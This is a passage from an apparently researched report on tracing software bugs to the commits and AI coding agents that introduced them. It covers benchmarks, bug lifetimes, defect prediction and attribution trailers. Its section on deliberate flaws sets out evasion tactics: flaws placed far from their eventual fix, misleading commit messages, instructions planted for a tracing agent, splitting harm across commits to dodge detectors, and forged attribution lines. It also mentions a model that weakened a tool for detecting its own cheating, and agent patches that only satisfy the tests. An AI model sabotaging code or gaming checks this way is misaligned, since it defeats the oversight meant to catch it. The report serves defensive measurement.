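In 22 of the 79 cases, Claude Code's answer differed from the oracle's in at least one attempt. Kondo and colleagues examined each case and decided that the agent was wrong in six and the oracle in seven. In one of those seven, the fix repaired an app's Android code, but the oracle's label named a commit that had changed only the iOS code. The commit just before it had introduced the bug.

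The other nine cases had no single right answer. Four were latent faults, in which one commit wrote the weak code and a later one triggered the failure. Two depended on whether a slow program or an automatic warning counts as a bug. Two involved the same change on different branches. In the last, the fix repaired two bugs.

The researchers then built a revised oracle. They corrected four of the seven wrong labels and removed the other three cases, for which they could not establish a single answer. They also removed all nine ambiguous cases, which left 67. They did not run the methods again, but scored the saved answers against the new labels:

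| Method | F1, original 79 cases | F1, revised 67 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.771 | 0.938 |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent | 0.696 | 0.826 |
| AgentSZZ | 0.685 | 0.806 |
| SZZ-Agent | 0.635 | 0.758 |
| LLM4SZZ | 0.606 | 0.728 |

The revision somewhat favors Claude Code, because the researchers looked most closely at cases where it disagreed with the oracle. Every case they removed was one that Claude Code had missed at least once. Where it agreed with the oracle, they checked that the named commit fitted the fix but did not look for other commits that might fit as well or better, so a mistake shared by Claude Code and the oracle would still count as a success. The other methods also improved, but by 12 or 13 points, compared with 17 for Claude Code.

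Claude Code's recall rose from 0.776 to 0.940, with roughly two-thirds of the improvement coming from removing cases and one-third from correcting labels. The higher figure represents an average of 63 correct answers in 67 cases, and the four corrected labels account for fewer than four of those answers. Without the corrections, recall on the same 67 cases would have been about 0.89.

Removing ambiguous cases is reasonable when comparing methods, because no method can be right when there is no agreed answer, but an investigator can't remove them. If all nine were counted as failures, recall would be 63 out of 76, or 0.83. That is a better guide to how well tracing would work in practice than 0.94, which measures the agent's recall when exactly one commit is to blame. Even 0.83 is based on a small number of Java bugs whose fixers knew the cause.

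The ambiguity affects the other scores too. AgentSZZ is instructed not to count a commit as introducing a bug if it merely triggers one that already exists. When a developer has named the triggering commit as the bug's source, AgentSZZ's answer is scored as wrong if it follows this instruction.

### Would deliberate flaws be harder to trace?

These oracles contain only bugs that somebody noticed, fixed and explained. The labels do not record whether anyone introduced a bug on purpose, but presumably nearly all were accidents. Using the scores to predict how well tracing would work on sabotage assumes that deliberate flaws resemble these accidents.

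A saboteur who knew how tracing works could avoid that resemblance. The simplest way would be to put the cause far from where developers will repair the damage. AgentSZZ finds fewer than half of the causes in other files, and Simple-SZZ-Agent can't find any of them. The saboteur could also choose a type of change that is rare in the oracles. Commits that only delete lines make up 5.3% of all Linux commits but 0.7% of the bug-introducing ones, so a method could fail on all of them without visibly lowering its score. Another option would be to split the harm between several commits. AgentSZZ tends to name only one commit per fix, which lowers its score little on Linux because so few fixes there have more than one cause.

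Deception could lower accuracy further. Claude Code managed without commit messages, but a missing message only forces the agent to read the diff, while a false one, such as "Simplify range check", might persuade it to skip the diff. A saboteur could also plant instructions for the tracing agent in a commit message or code comment. The tracing agent may itself be unreliable, like the model in Anthropic's experiment that weakened a tool for detecting its own cheating.

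On the other hand, some deliberate flaws should be easier to trace than accidental ones. Malicious code often has no other purpose, so the fix deletes it, and running blame on the deleted lines identifies the commit that added them. If the maintainer of myNetwork had merged the dropper in July 2026, a fix removing it could have been traced this way. Developers who realise they are dealing with an attack are also likely to investigate it more thoroughly than an ordinary crash and to describe the fix in more detail.

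Accuracy is therefore likely to be high for planted programs and low for subtle omissions by a saboteur who expects an investigation. A single average across all sabotage would hide this difference.

A controlled test could measure how well tracing methods work on deliberate flaws compared with accidental ones. Researchers would add pairs of flaws to copies of real projects. Both flaws in a pair would cause the same type of failure, but one would be written by somebody trying to make an honest improvement and the other by somebody trying to do harm without being traced. Ordinary development would continue on top of them for a while, and then programmers who did not know where the flaws came from would report and fix them. The researchers would run the tracing methods on both groups of fixes and compare recall. A second version of the test could let the saboteurs see the tracing method beforehand.

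Such a test would have to be larger than most existing ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 80% to 70%, it would need about 290 fixes in each group, or somewhat fewer if the pairs were closely matched. Risse and Böhme's test on recent Linux fixes used 100, and Kondo and colleagues used 79.

None of the tracing studies described here included deliberate flaws. Researchers could still use the published data to score each method separately on the kinds of change a saboteur would prefer, such as removing a check or putting the flaw in a different file from its eventual fix. This would show how much a saboteur could gain by choosing the right kind of flaw, but not how much more they could gain by lying about it.

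## How late the evidence arrives, and whether commits can be flagged sooner

SZZ and the agents that improve on it start from a fix. In the invented project, the fix came after two months, because a user happened to ask for reading number 5,000. If nobody had asked for it, the weakened check would still be in the code, and the agent's commit would look as harmless as the commits around it.

### How long flaws stay in the code

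When Linux kernel developers fix a bug, they use a "Fixes:" line to name the commit that introduced it, so the time between the two commits shows how long the bug lasted. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, measured this time for 125,183 pairs of bug and fix. Half of the bugs lasted less than 0.7 years. The mean was higher, at 2.1 years, because 13.5% lasted more than five years and 4.2% more than ten.

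Bugs that appear only under unusual conditions last longest. Race conditions, in which the result depends on the exact timing of two tasks, lasted 5.1 years on average, compared with 2.2 years for null-pointer errors, which tend to crash the program. One memory leak, which a developer introduced in 2006 while fixing a different bug, lasted 19 years. Triggering it required running a particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes.

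Security flaws can also survive for years. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, measured the lifetimes of published vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. The mean was 1,501 days, a little over four years, and projects differed widely:

| Project | Mean lifetime (days) | Median lifetime (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 758 | 585 |
| Firefox | 1,339 | 1,082 |
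| Linux kernel | 1,733 | 1,364 |
| OpenSSL | 2,602 | 2,509 |
| Tcpdump | 3,169 | 3,236 |

For most of these vulnerabilities, the researchers had to use the commits that blame returned to estimate when the vulnerability was introduced. Where they could check the estimates, individual ones were often wrong by years, but the errors largely cancelled out and the average was only 117 days too high.

The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, so the share of vulnerabilities fixed within *t* days of being introduced is about 1 − e^(−t/1501), or 22% after one year. A company that judged an agent on its first year would miss about four-fifths of the vulnerabilities that will eventually come to light, even if tracing never failed.

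*The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* also found that half of the vulnerabilities it studied remained unfixed for more than a year. Developers removed most of them by adding code, often a check on input. SZZ handles this kind of fix worst, so a typical security flaw is fixed late and is hard to trace to the commit that introduced it.

Part of the delay comes after somebody notices the problem. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how developers deal with kernel bugs, followed 6,946 fixed bugs reported by syzbot, an automatic testing service. The median time from the first crash to the fix was 35 days, and 13% took more than a year. On average, about half of the wait passed before anyone posted a first patch. Qu's sample is different, but the comparison suggests that developers usually spend far longer unaware of a bug than repairing it.

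### Why recent commits look clean

A study of bug lifetimes has to stop at some date, and some bugs outlast it. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014) calls the lifetime of such a fault right-censored, the standard term. If researchers have found the fault, they at least know it lasted until the study ended. The problem is worse with traced bugs, because a commit whose bug nobody has found looks exactly like a commit without one.

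Qu's figures by year of introduction show how misleading this can be:

| Year introduced | Mean lifetime | Found within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 9.9 years | 0% |
| 2014 | 3.9 years | 31% |
| 2018 | 1.7 years | 54% |
| 2022 | 0.8 years | 69% |

The mean time from introducing a bug to fixing it falls more than tenfold at least partly because, as Qu points out, the means are right-censored. Qu collected the data in January 2026, when no bug from 2022 could be more than about four years old. Qu considers the last column a fairer comparison and reads it as real progress, but that column has problems too. Kernel developers only began using the "Fixes:" line in late 2013, so a bug introduced in 2010 and fixed within a year could hardly have entered the data, which explains the 0%. The 69% is a share of only the 2022 bugs that developers had already fixed, and it will fall as they find the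 slower ones. Some of the improvement may still be real, since automatic testing of the kernel expanded in those years.

Comparing agents with people is also misleading when their commits differ in age. Suppose that tracing has linked bugs to 20 of 1,000 commits an agent made three months ago, and to 60 of 1,000 human commits from two years ago. If only 10 of the human commits had traced bugs after their first three months, the agent's rate is twice the human rate at the same age, even though its current count is a third of the human one.

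To correct for unequal waiting time, researchers can follow every commit from the day of its merge and compare groups at equal ages, as medical researchers do with patients who joined a trial at different times. This can't show what will happen at an age that no agent commit has reached, and it relies on developers searching both kinds of code equally hard for bugs.

### Foresight-SWE

Late evidence would matter less if agents avoided the mistakes that take people months to notice. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do with a benchmark called Foresight-SWE, which contains 212 pairs of real pull requests from 35 open-source projects. The first pull request in each pair introduced a defect, and the second fixed it.

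Their opening example comes from Pytest, a program that runs other programs' tests. A contributor changed Pytest to recognise a virtual environment (a folder that holds a project's installed packages) by looking for a standard marker file. Reviewers approved the change. But conda, a widely used package manager, did not create that file, so Pytest began running the installed packages' own tests. By day 23 users had reported widespread breakage, and a fix followed on day 25.

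The researchers started with 11,609 candidate pairs, each consisting of a repair and the earlier request thought to have introduced the bug. In some pairs, a developer had named the earlier request. For more than 90%, the researchers used SZZ and chose the request that had introduced the most lines changed by the repair. They tested this step on 376 pairs for which maintainers had identified the earlier request. SZZ proposed a request for 262 of them, and 90 of those proposals were wrong. Two language models then judged each proposal and rejected 77 of the wrong ones and 18 of the right ones, which left an error rate of 7.8% among the remaining proposals. The researchers also ran the tests from both requests and discarded pairs that did not behave as expected.

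Each agent received the project as it stood before the first request, along with a task description that gave no hint of the defect. Afterward, the researchers ran the tests for the task and then the tests from the later repair. Across eleven models, agents completed the task in 60.7% of cases on average, but they both completed it and avoided the defect in only 14.8%. About three-quarters of the solutions that completed the task therefore failed at least one test for the later defect. The best model, Claude Opus 5, did both in 24.5% of cases.

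One task concerned a library that builds a class from a list of fields. The agents had to change the order of two steps. Users often supplied the fields through a Python generator, which can be read only once. In the new order, the library read the generator twice and got nothing the second time. All eleven models missed the problem, which the real repair fixed by changing a single line.

When the researchers described one of these defects to five of the models and asked for a fix, the models succeeded in 91.2% of cases. The same five models avoided the defect unprompted in 19.9% of cases. They did somewhat worse when the defect produced a wrong result without an error message, as it did in 129 of the 212 pairs.

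Patel and colleagues also tried two ways of making agents look further ahead. In one, they told the agent to consider cases the task did not mention. In the other, they used the review command built into the agent's software, which had the agent inspect and correct its finished work.

| Model | Setting | Completed the task | Also avoided the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No help | 84% | 18% |
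| | Instruction | 83% | 32% |
| | Self-review | 70% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | No help | 78% | 25% |
| | Instruction | 75% | 33% |
| | Self-review | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No help | 60% | 17% |
| | Instruction | 45% | 14% |
| | Self-review | 57% | 18% |

In their introduction, the researchers write that popular code review skills did not increase the share of defects avoided. In their own results, however, self-review raised that share for all three models, although the gain for Sonnet 5 was only three tasks. Each model also completed fewer of the original tasks after correcting its own work.

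The 14.8% doesn't measure how often agents write faulty code, because the researchers picked tasks on which a developer had already made a mistake. The original changes would all score zero. The benchmark also contains only defects that somebody found, fixed and could reproduce, and both requests had to date from 2021 to 2026, which excludes very long-lived defects. The figure does suggest that agents tend to repeat mistakes that got past human reviewers. If so, agents' mistakes may take about as long to appear as developers' mistakes do.

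### The agent keeps working

The median time between the two pull requests in Foresight-SWE was 88 days, and the longest was 1,215. If an agent merges ten changes a day and one of them contains a defect that developers repair after 88 days, the agent will have merged 880 more changes by then.

If 2% of the agent's changes are defective, those 880 contain about 18 further defects. Assuming an exponential distribution with a median of 88 days, developers will have repaired only about five of the 18 by that date. Tracing would put the agent's defect rate at 0.6%, less than a third of the true rate. If the 18 defects were vulnerabilities with the lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, developers would have repaired an average of 0.5 by then. Tracing would probably link no vulnerabilities to the agent, even though 17 or 18 remained in the code.

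The evidence may also be about an agent that nobody uses any more. A company can replace the model inside a product without changing the product's name, and bugs traced to the old model are weak evidence about the new one.

### More flaws found, few of them fixed

AI has begun to shorten the time that flaws go unnoticed. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, started in April 2026, gives selected companies and open-source projects access to the Mythos model to search for vulnerabilities. By May, Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Old flaws that might have stayed hidden for years can now become starting points for tracing, provided somebody fixes them.

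So far, repairs have not kept up with findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger in early November, of which 217 were labeled "fixed". Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. The ledger also listed 1,654 duplicates. The developers of curl, a program for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

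The overall fix rate of 0.6% (217 of 37,966) understates how much maintainers fixed of what they received, because most of the findings had not yet reached them. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Anthropic had reported a further 4,866 to maintainers, so maintainers had fixed about 4% of what they had received. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's data and found part of the criticism unsupported. It also notes that the ledger covers only open-source projects, so it omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products.

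Checking the reports takes work too. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

Investigators may be able to trace a flaw before it is fixed. Risse and Böhme's tracing agent was only slightly less accurate when it had a fix's commit message but not its code. A detailed vulnerability report contains much of the same information, so an agent might trace a flaw as soon as somebody has confirmed it, which would save weeks or months. Tracing from a report may not be as accurate, though, because whoever writes a fix message already knows what the fix was.

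Bulk searching also creates a new bias. If companies use their models to search old, widely used code first, they will trace many flaws to the people who wrote it, while newer agent-written code will still appear to have few. A fair comparison would require searching both with the same tool.

### Patches that do not fix the flaw

Maintainers could clear the backlog faster by letting agents write the patches. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, 2026), a study from the security company 1Password, examines whether such patches work. The researchers gave ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six serious vulnerabilities in software such as Chrome and the Linux kernel. Developers had disclosed all six between March and May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the real fixes in training.

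The researchers varied how much freedom the models had, how accurate their information was and how the request was worded. Some agents had one attempt, while others could work freely or test a patch and try again. Each model then graded its own patches and the other's. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known route to the vulnerability without wrongly changing how the program behaved.

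Few did, and many patches closed only some of the routes. Others added a check that satisfied the tests without fixing the underlying fault, or changed the program's behaviour in ways that were easy to overlook. The researchers had expected agents to fail or create new vulnerabilities more than 30% of the time, and they write that the results were worse.

The tasks were very different from those in Foresight-SWE, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the 91.2% reported there. Patel and colleagues rated 59% of their repairs as less than 15 minutes' work and accepted any that passed the tests. Mierczuk and colleagues chose complicated vulnerabilities whose real fixes touched several files, functions or code paths, and they required more than passing the tests. Their six cases show that a test-based score can count incomplete patches as successes, but they are too few and too hard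 to show how agents perform on ordinary security patches.

People also write incomplete fixes. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) examined incomplete fixes in the Linux kernel and found that most were discovered within 50 to 200 days. In one case, a spelling error in a security fix caused a data leak that went unnoticed for 1,564 days.

An incomplete patch can also lead later tracing to the wrong author. Suppose Priya left a bounds check out of her original function, an agent adds one that covers only some cases, and Tom later corrects the agent's line. SZZ will attribute the remaining fault to the agent, although the agent reduced the damage and Priya's omission was the original cause. If agents patch thousands of old flaws this way, their records will include many faults that people introduced.

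### Scoring a commit when it arrives

Tracing past flaws can supply examples that help flag new ones before they cause harm. Just-in-time defect prediction uses this idea to score a commit's risk of containing a bug when someone submits it. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Run SZZ on the project's past fixes. Label the commits it identifies as bug-introducing and all the others as safe.
2. Describe each commit by a set of features. Patel and colleagues cite work by Kamei and colleagues from 2013 for features such as a change's size, the files it touches and the developer's experience. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025) adds information from the commit message.
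3. Train a model to tell the two groups apart from their features. Newer models also read the changed code itself.
4. Give each new commit a score, so that reviewers can start with the riskiest.

Qu built a detector of this kind, VulnBERT, from the kernel data. It combines a language model that reads the change with 51 hand-designed features, such as whether the change acquires a lock without releasing it. Qu trained it on commits up to 2023 and tested it on commits from 2024. It caught 92.2% of the bug-introducing commits and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the safe ones. A conventional model that used only the hand-designed features caught 76.8% and wrongly flagged 15.9%.

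Qu also reports that 98.7% of VulnBERT's alarms were correct. Together, these three figures imply that about half of the commits in the test introduced a bug. In a real project the proportion is normally much lower, and false alarms take up a larger share of the total. The next table applies the same detection rates to projects with fewer bad commits:

| Detector | Correct alarms if half of commits are bad | If 1 in 20 is bad | If 1 in 1,000 is bad |
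|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made features only | 83% | 20% | 0.5% |
| VulnBERT | 99% | 80% | 7% |

If one commit in 20 were bad, VulnBERT would still be very useful. If one in 1,000 were bad, which may be closer to the rate of sabotage, a reviewer would check about 13 harmless commits for every harmful one. That extra work might be acceptable for a project that handles bank transfers, but probably not for one that a volunteer maintains at weekends.

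Right-censoring affects the test too, because a commit from 2024 counted as bug-introducing only if developers had fixed its bug by January 2026. The test therefore treated commits with the slowest bugs to be fixed as safe, although an early warning would help most with those bugs. Qu also warns that the model may fail on logic errors, bugs that span several files, and projects other than Linux.

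### Wrong labels and late labels

Because the training labels come from tracing, a predictor can learn tracing's mistakes. If SZZ often traces bugs to commits that only reformatted a line, the predictor may learn that reformatting is risky. SZZ also finds nothing when a fix only adds a check, so the commit that left the check out is labeled safe in the training data.

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the choice of labels matters for predicting vulnerabilities (*One Strategy Does Not Fit All*, 2026). They produced 28 training sets by labelling about 140,000 commits from OpenSSL and the Linux kernel in different ways. They then used these sets to train six models and tested every model on the same carefully checked commits.

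The labelling methods disagreed even about which commits were security fixes. In OpenSSL, two automatic methods that used the same information had only 16 fixes in common. Another 113 appeared only in the first method's list, and 145 only in the second's. A third method, which searched commit messages for suspicious words, returned 1,086 commits.

The most accurate labels did not always produce the best predictor. The most reliable combination for deciding whether commits were risky and ranking them by risk was manually identified fixes traced with V-SZZ, the SZZ variant for security flaws. This combination significantly outperformed 11 of the 15 alternatives. For ranking, tracing with the original SZZ remained competitive with manual tracing. Labels from a language model helped most for locating the vulnerable lines within a commit.

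Tran and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between label quality and coverage. A small set of excellent labels may contain too few kinds of flaw for a model to learn from. Better tracing agents therefore might not improve early warnings unless they also traced enough bugs.

Researchers can try to remove bad labels before training. *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-validation to estimate how trustworthy each example is, then filters out the doubtful ones. The method beat earlier ones by up to about 6% on the paper's main measure, but it also changed how the model represents code, so cleaner labels may account for only part of the gain.

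Filtering can't supply labels for bugs that haven't been found yet. *KG-Commit* (2026) cites earlier evidence that predictors become less accurate over time because the kinds of commits that cause bugs change. Retraining on recent commits could help, but their labels are the least complete. The median vulnerability lifetime is about three years, so a team that waits for half of the security labels will train on code from 2023, before agents wrote much of it. If the team trains on this year's code instead, the data will include agents' commits, but nearly all of them will be labeled safe, including any whose vulnerabilities haven't been found yet.

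### When the author is an agent

Some features also lose their meaning for agents. Developer experience normally measures an author's previous work, on the assumption that people who know a project make fewer mistakes in it. An agent with one account and 5,000 commits would count as the most experienced member of the team, and a predictor that had learned to associate experience with fewer bugs would rate its commits as the least risky on that measure. But the agent may have started its latest task with no memory of the earlier ones, and a new model may have replaced the one that wrote most of the commits.

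If each session commits under a new name, the agent will always look like a beginner. If a developer commits the agent's code under their own name, the agent will appear to have that person's track record. Useful replacements for experience might include the model's version, how much of the project the agent read before making the change, and whether it ran the tests. Most of this information is in the agent's logs, not in the repository.

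Size is easier to measure, but it may not indicate the same risk for agents as for people. Claude Code's typical pull request in Kraishan's data was far larger than a human one, so a predictor trained on people's commits would flag much of its work for size alone. Larger changes do have more places for bugs, but someone would have to check whether the risk rises with size for agents as it does for people.

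A high risk score for a whole commit also does not identify the defect. In Foresight-SWE, agents struggled to notice the defect but could usually repair it once someone had described it. A warning that identifies a line and a likely fault would therefore help an agent much more than a warning that its change is risky. This is a reason to collect the more accurate labels that Tran and colleagues found useful for locating vulnerable lines.

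### From risky commits to malicious ones

A defect predictor flags changes that resemble past accidental bugs, and deliberate sabotage may not resemble them. The agent's commit in the invented project changed one line in one file, so a predictor based on size and spread would rank it among the safest commits of the month, whether the agent had weakened the check by mistake or on purpose.

A detector for malicious commits would need other clues. It could compare the message with the change and flag a commit called "Simplify range check" that makes the code accept numbers it used to reject. It could also give more weight to files that control passwords, releases or automatic updates, or look for code that the stated task doesn't need. Looking for unneeded code might have caught the malware in the July 2026 pull request, which came with a genuine bug fix. None of these methods would reliably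 expose a missing check that an honest programmer could have forgotten.

Training such a detector is difficult because confirmed cases of sabotage are rare. Researchers could plant harmful changes in copies of real projects, but the detector might then learn to recognize the habits of the people or models that wrote those changes.

A saboteur that can obtain a detector's score before submitting a change can rewrite the change until the score falls, perhaps by splitting it into several small commits. It can't do this with tracing, because a trace starts from a later fix, and the saboteur can only guess which lines a developer will repair.

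## Identifying agent commits and tracing bugs at their volume

Tracing a bug leads to a commit, but an investigator still has to link that commit to an agent. Whether the agent leaves any sign that it wrote the commit depends on the product and its settings.

### Four kinds of trace

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) looked for four kinds of evidence of coding agents in World of Code, a research archive that indexes more than 180 million Git repositories.

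1. Bot accounts. The agent commits under its own name and email address, as OpenHands does.
2. Message signatures. The agent's software adds fixed text to the commit message, such as "Generated with Claude Code" or a line naming Claude as co-author.
3. Author-name tags. The developer remains the author, but a tag such as "(aider)", for the coding agent Aider, follows their name.
4. Configuration files. The project contains a settings or instruction file for an agent, such as CLAUDE.md. This shows that somebody set the agent up, but not which commits it wrote.

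Searching for only one of these traces can miss most of an agent's activity. In the archive's October 2025 snapshot, the researchers found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, but looking up its bot account found only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Nearly all the rest had a signature in the commit message. Only four projects had an Aider configuration file, but 355 developers had put Aider's tag on 25,215 commits. By contrast, GitHub Copilot's configuration file was in 92,276 projects, but Copilot left traces in fewer than 0.5% of commits.

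Counting pull requests instead of commits produces a different list of agents. Khosravani and Mockus compared their October 2025 counts with AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025:

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
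| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

AIDev lists 84,704 repositories with pull requests from Codex, but the commit search found Codex in only 37 of them. Someone who traces bugs to commits and then looks for signatures would therefore hardly ever attribute a bug to Codex, however much of the code it wrote. AIDev, in turn, missed 79% of the repositories where the commit search found Claude Code over the same period.

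Khosravani and Mockus call their total a lower bound, because commits from an agent that leaves none of these traces look like a person's. A developer can switch the signature off or copy code out of a chat window. Of the 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file in the April 2026 snapshot, 36.4% had no commit with Claude's account or signature. Some of those projects may never have used the agent, but others probably used it without recording it in their commits.

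False matches inflate the total. The researchers checked 495 matches by hand. All the matches based on bot accounts were correct, but only 75% of those based on message signatures were correct in the October 2025 sample, and 90.5% in the April 2026 sample. In one sample, none of the eight commits listing "Claude" as the author came from the agent, because some programmers are named Claude. The total is therefore a lower bound only if the search missed more commits than it falsely matched. This is very likely, but nobody knows how many it missed.

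### What happens when agents count as people

Studies that compare agents with people usually count work as human if it shows no trace of an agent. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, recognise an agent's pull request by its branch name (one beginning "codex/", for example), by Devin's bot account or by a line crediting Claude. They count a pull request with none of these signs as human unless its author is a bot, so an agent's unmarked pull request is also counted as human if it comes from a person's account.

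Suppose a project has 1,000 commits. Agents wrote 400, of which 6% introduced a bug, and people wrote 600, of which 3% did. A detector recognises only 100 of the agents' commits, so the other 300 count as human. The human group now has 900 commits and 36 bugs, 18 from people and 18 from agents, which is a rate of 4%. The measured difference between agents and people is two percentage points, although the true difference is three.

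In general, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by the share of commits in the "human" group that people actually wrote. Here that share is 600 ÷ 900, or two-thirds. Collecting more commits does not reduce this error.

This calculation assumes that the recognised commits are typical of the agents' work. If careful developers are more likely to leave the signature on, the comparison can even reverse which group appears to introduce bugs more often. Suppose 3 of the 100 recognised commits introduced a bug, and 21 of the 300 hidden ones did. The agents' true rate is still 6%, but the measured rates are 3% for agents and 4.3% for people.

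### Asking developers to say so

Projects could avoid guesswork by requiring contributors to disclose their use of AI. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined 281 AI policies in popular open-source projects and found that 137 (48.8%) require disclosure, 13 explicitly do not, and the other 131 give no guidance. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) reports a similar share, 60 of 118. Some of these requirements are weak. The second study lists Electron, a toolkit for desktop programs, as requiring disclosure, but Electron's policy reads "We encourage disclosure".

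The location of the disclosure also matters for tracing. Some projects ask for it in the pull request description, which is stored on GitHub, not in the Git history. Others ask for a trailer, a line in a fixed format at the end of the commit message. A trailer is more useful for tracing because it is part of the commit that `git blame` identifies. The project behind FreeCAD, a design program, asks for both.

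Searching commit messages for the names of AI tools is a poor way to identify agent commits. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) found 13,617 commits that mentioned an AI tool, but only 31% clearly credited AI with generating or helping with the change. Most of the others just referred to a tool, as in "add Copilot support".

Linux kernel developers tried a commit-message trailer and abandoned it within a year. In July 2025, Gilbert (2025) proposed a "Generated-by" line that would name the tool, with the prompt in the commit message where possible. *Add AI coding assistant configuration to Linux kernel* proposed that AI assistants list themselves as co-developers, with their model version. By early 2026, kernel developers had settled on a rule that called for an "Assisted-by" line with the agent's name and model version.

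Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled on the mailing list that the developers had wanted such detail partly because of copyright. The other reason was that if a model turned out to be prone to particular types of security flaw, the project could find that model's commits. An investigator looking for systematic flaws would need this ability, although Corbet would not guess whether it would ever prove useful.

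This level of detail lasted about half a year. Some developers objected that the names were free advertising for AI companies, and in July Corbet circulated a patch that shortened the line to "Assisted-by: LLM". With the shorter line, reviewers could still identify assisted commits but not which model was used. Corbet also said that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before applying patches.

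Few contributors used the tag in either form. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, counted 31 tagged commits in version 7.0. Corbet found 706, about 5%, in the first test release of 7.2. Version 7.3 had 1,884 tagged commits out of 18,533, about 10%, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors were using language models.

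If that guess also held for commits, 90% of them would be AI-assisted and only 10% would carry the tag. Eight of every nine untagged commits would then be AI-assisted, so comparing tagged with untagged commits would show only a ninth of the true difference. A real gap of three percentage points would appear as a third of a point.

Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that many contributors did not know about the rule and others ignored it on purpose. In a message that Stoakes (2026) quotes, Vlastimil Babka pointed out that nobody can enforce such a rule, because people can deny using AI. In another mailing-list reply, a developer asked how much AI help should count, since a patch that a model wrote in one go differs from one that a person then reviewed carefully. Konstantin Ryabitsev had suggested recording the kind of help in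 the tag, for example as "LLM [design, codegen, tests]".

In October 2026 the kernel's leading maintainers agreed to drop the tag, and by early November the requirement was gone from the official guidance. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, argued that what matters is whether contributors understand their code, whatever tools they use. That is a reasonable test for accepting a patch, and a human still has to sign off and take responsibility for it. But without the tag, later investigators have no record of which model helped.

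Khosravani and Mockus want a standard attribution line across all projects, similar to the Linux kernel's "Signed-off-by". A common format would make honest labels easier to find. It would do little against sabotage, because the line is only text, and a saboteur can leave it out or name a rival's agent. The company that runs an agent could prevent forgery by signing the agent's commits with a cryptographic key. Even then, a developer could copy the code into an unsigned commit.

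### How much there is to trace

Khosravani and Mockus counted over 320,000 agent commits in the peak month of their data, which ends in April 2026. In projects where at least one commit carried an agent's trace, the agents' share of commits, excluding conventional bots, rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March.

These counts are now far too low to rely on. The April list of agents omits Copilot's coding agent, which had led the October count. Rojas reported GitHub data showing that coding agents have opened 110 million pull requests. Spread evenly over the two years since late 2024, that would be about 4.6 million a month, or 14 times the monthly commit count, and each pull request normally contains at least one commit. The current monthly figure is probably much higher, since agents' use has grown steeply.

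Single projects are growing too. Linux maintainers accepted a record 19,671 commits during the 7.4 merge window, the period for adding new work to a release, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). Torvalds thought AI might not be the only cause. Rudra (2026), in *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge*, mentions that people expect 7.4 to be a long-term support version, which would give developers a reason to hurry their work in. With the tag gone, no one can tell from the commit history how much of the increase came from agents.

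### What tracing costs

Tracing itself is cheap. When Kondo and colleagues compared methods on 79 Java fixes, they also recorded the price and duration of each run. All the methods in this table used Claude Sonnet 5. The last column divides the cost per trace by recall on the original 79 cases, and the middle columns scale the averages up to 100,000 fixes:

| Method | Cost per trace | Seconds per trace | Cost of 100,000 | Machine-hours for 100,000 | Cost per correct commit |
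|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4SZZ | $0.090 | 52 | $9,000 | 1,440 | $0.15 |
| AgentSZZ | $0.137 | 33 | $13,700 | 930 | $0.21 |
| Claude Code | $0.166 | 50 | $16,600 | 1,390 | $0.21 |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent | $0.266 | 81 | $26,600 | 2,250 | $0.38 |
| SZZ-Agent | $0.453 | 113 | $45,300 | 3,130 | $0.74 |

With Claude Code, 100,000 traces would take about 1,400 machine-hours, or 14 hours if 100 ran at once. If developers eventually fix a bug in 1% of the 110 million pull requests, tracing all 1.1 million fixes would cost about $183,000, which a large software company could easily afford.

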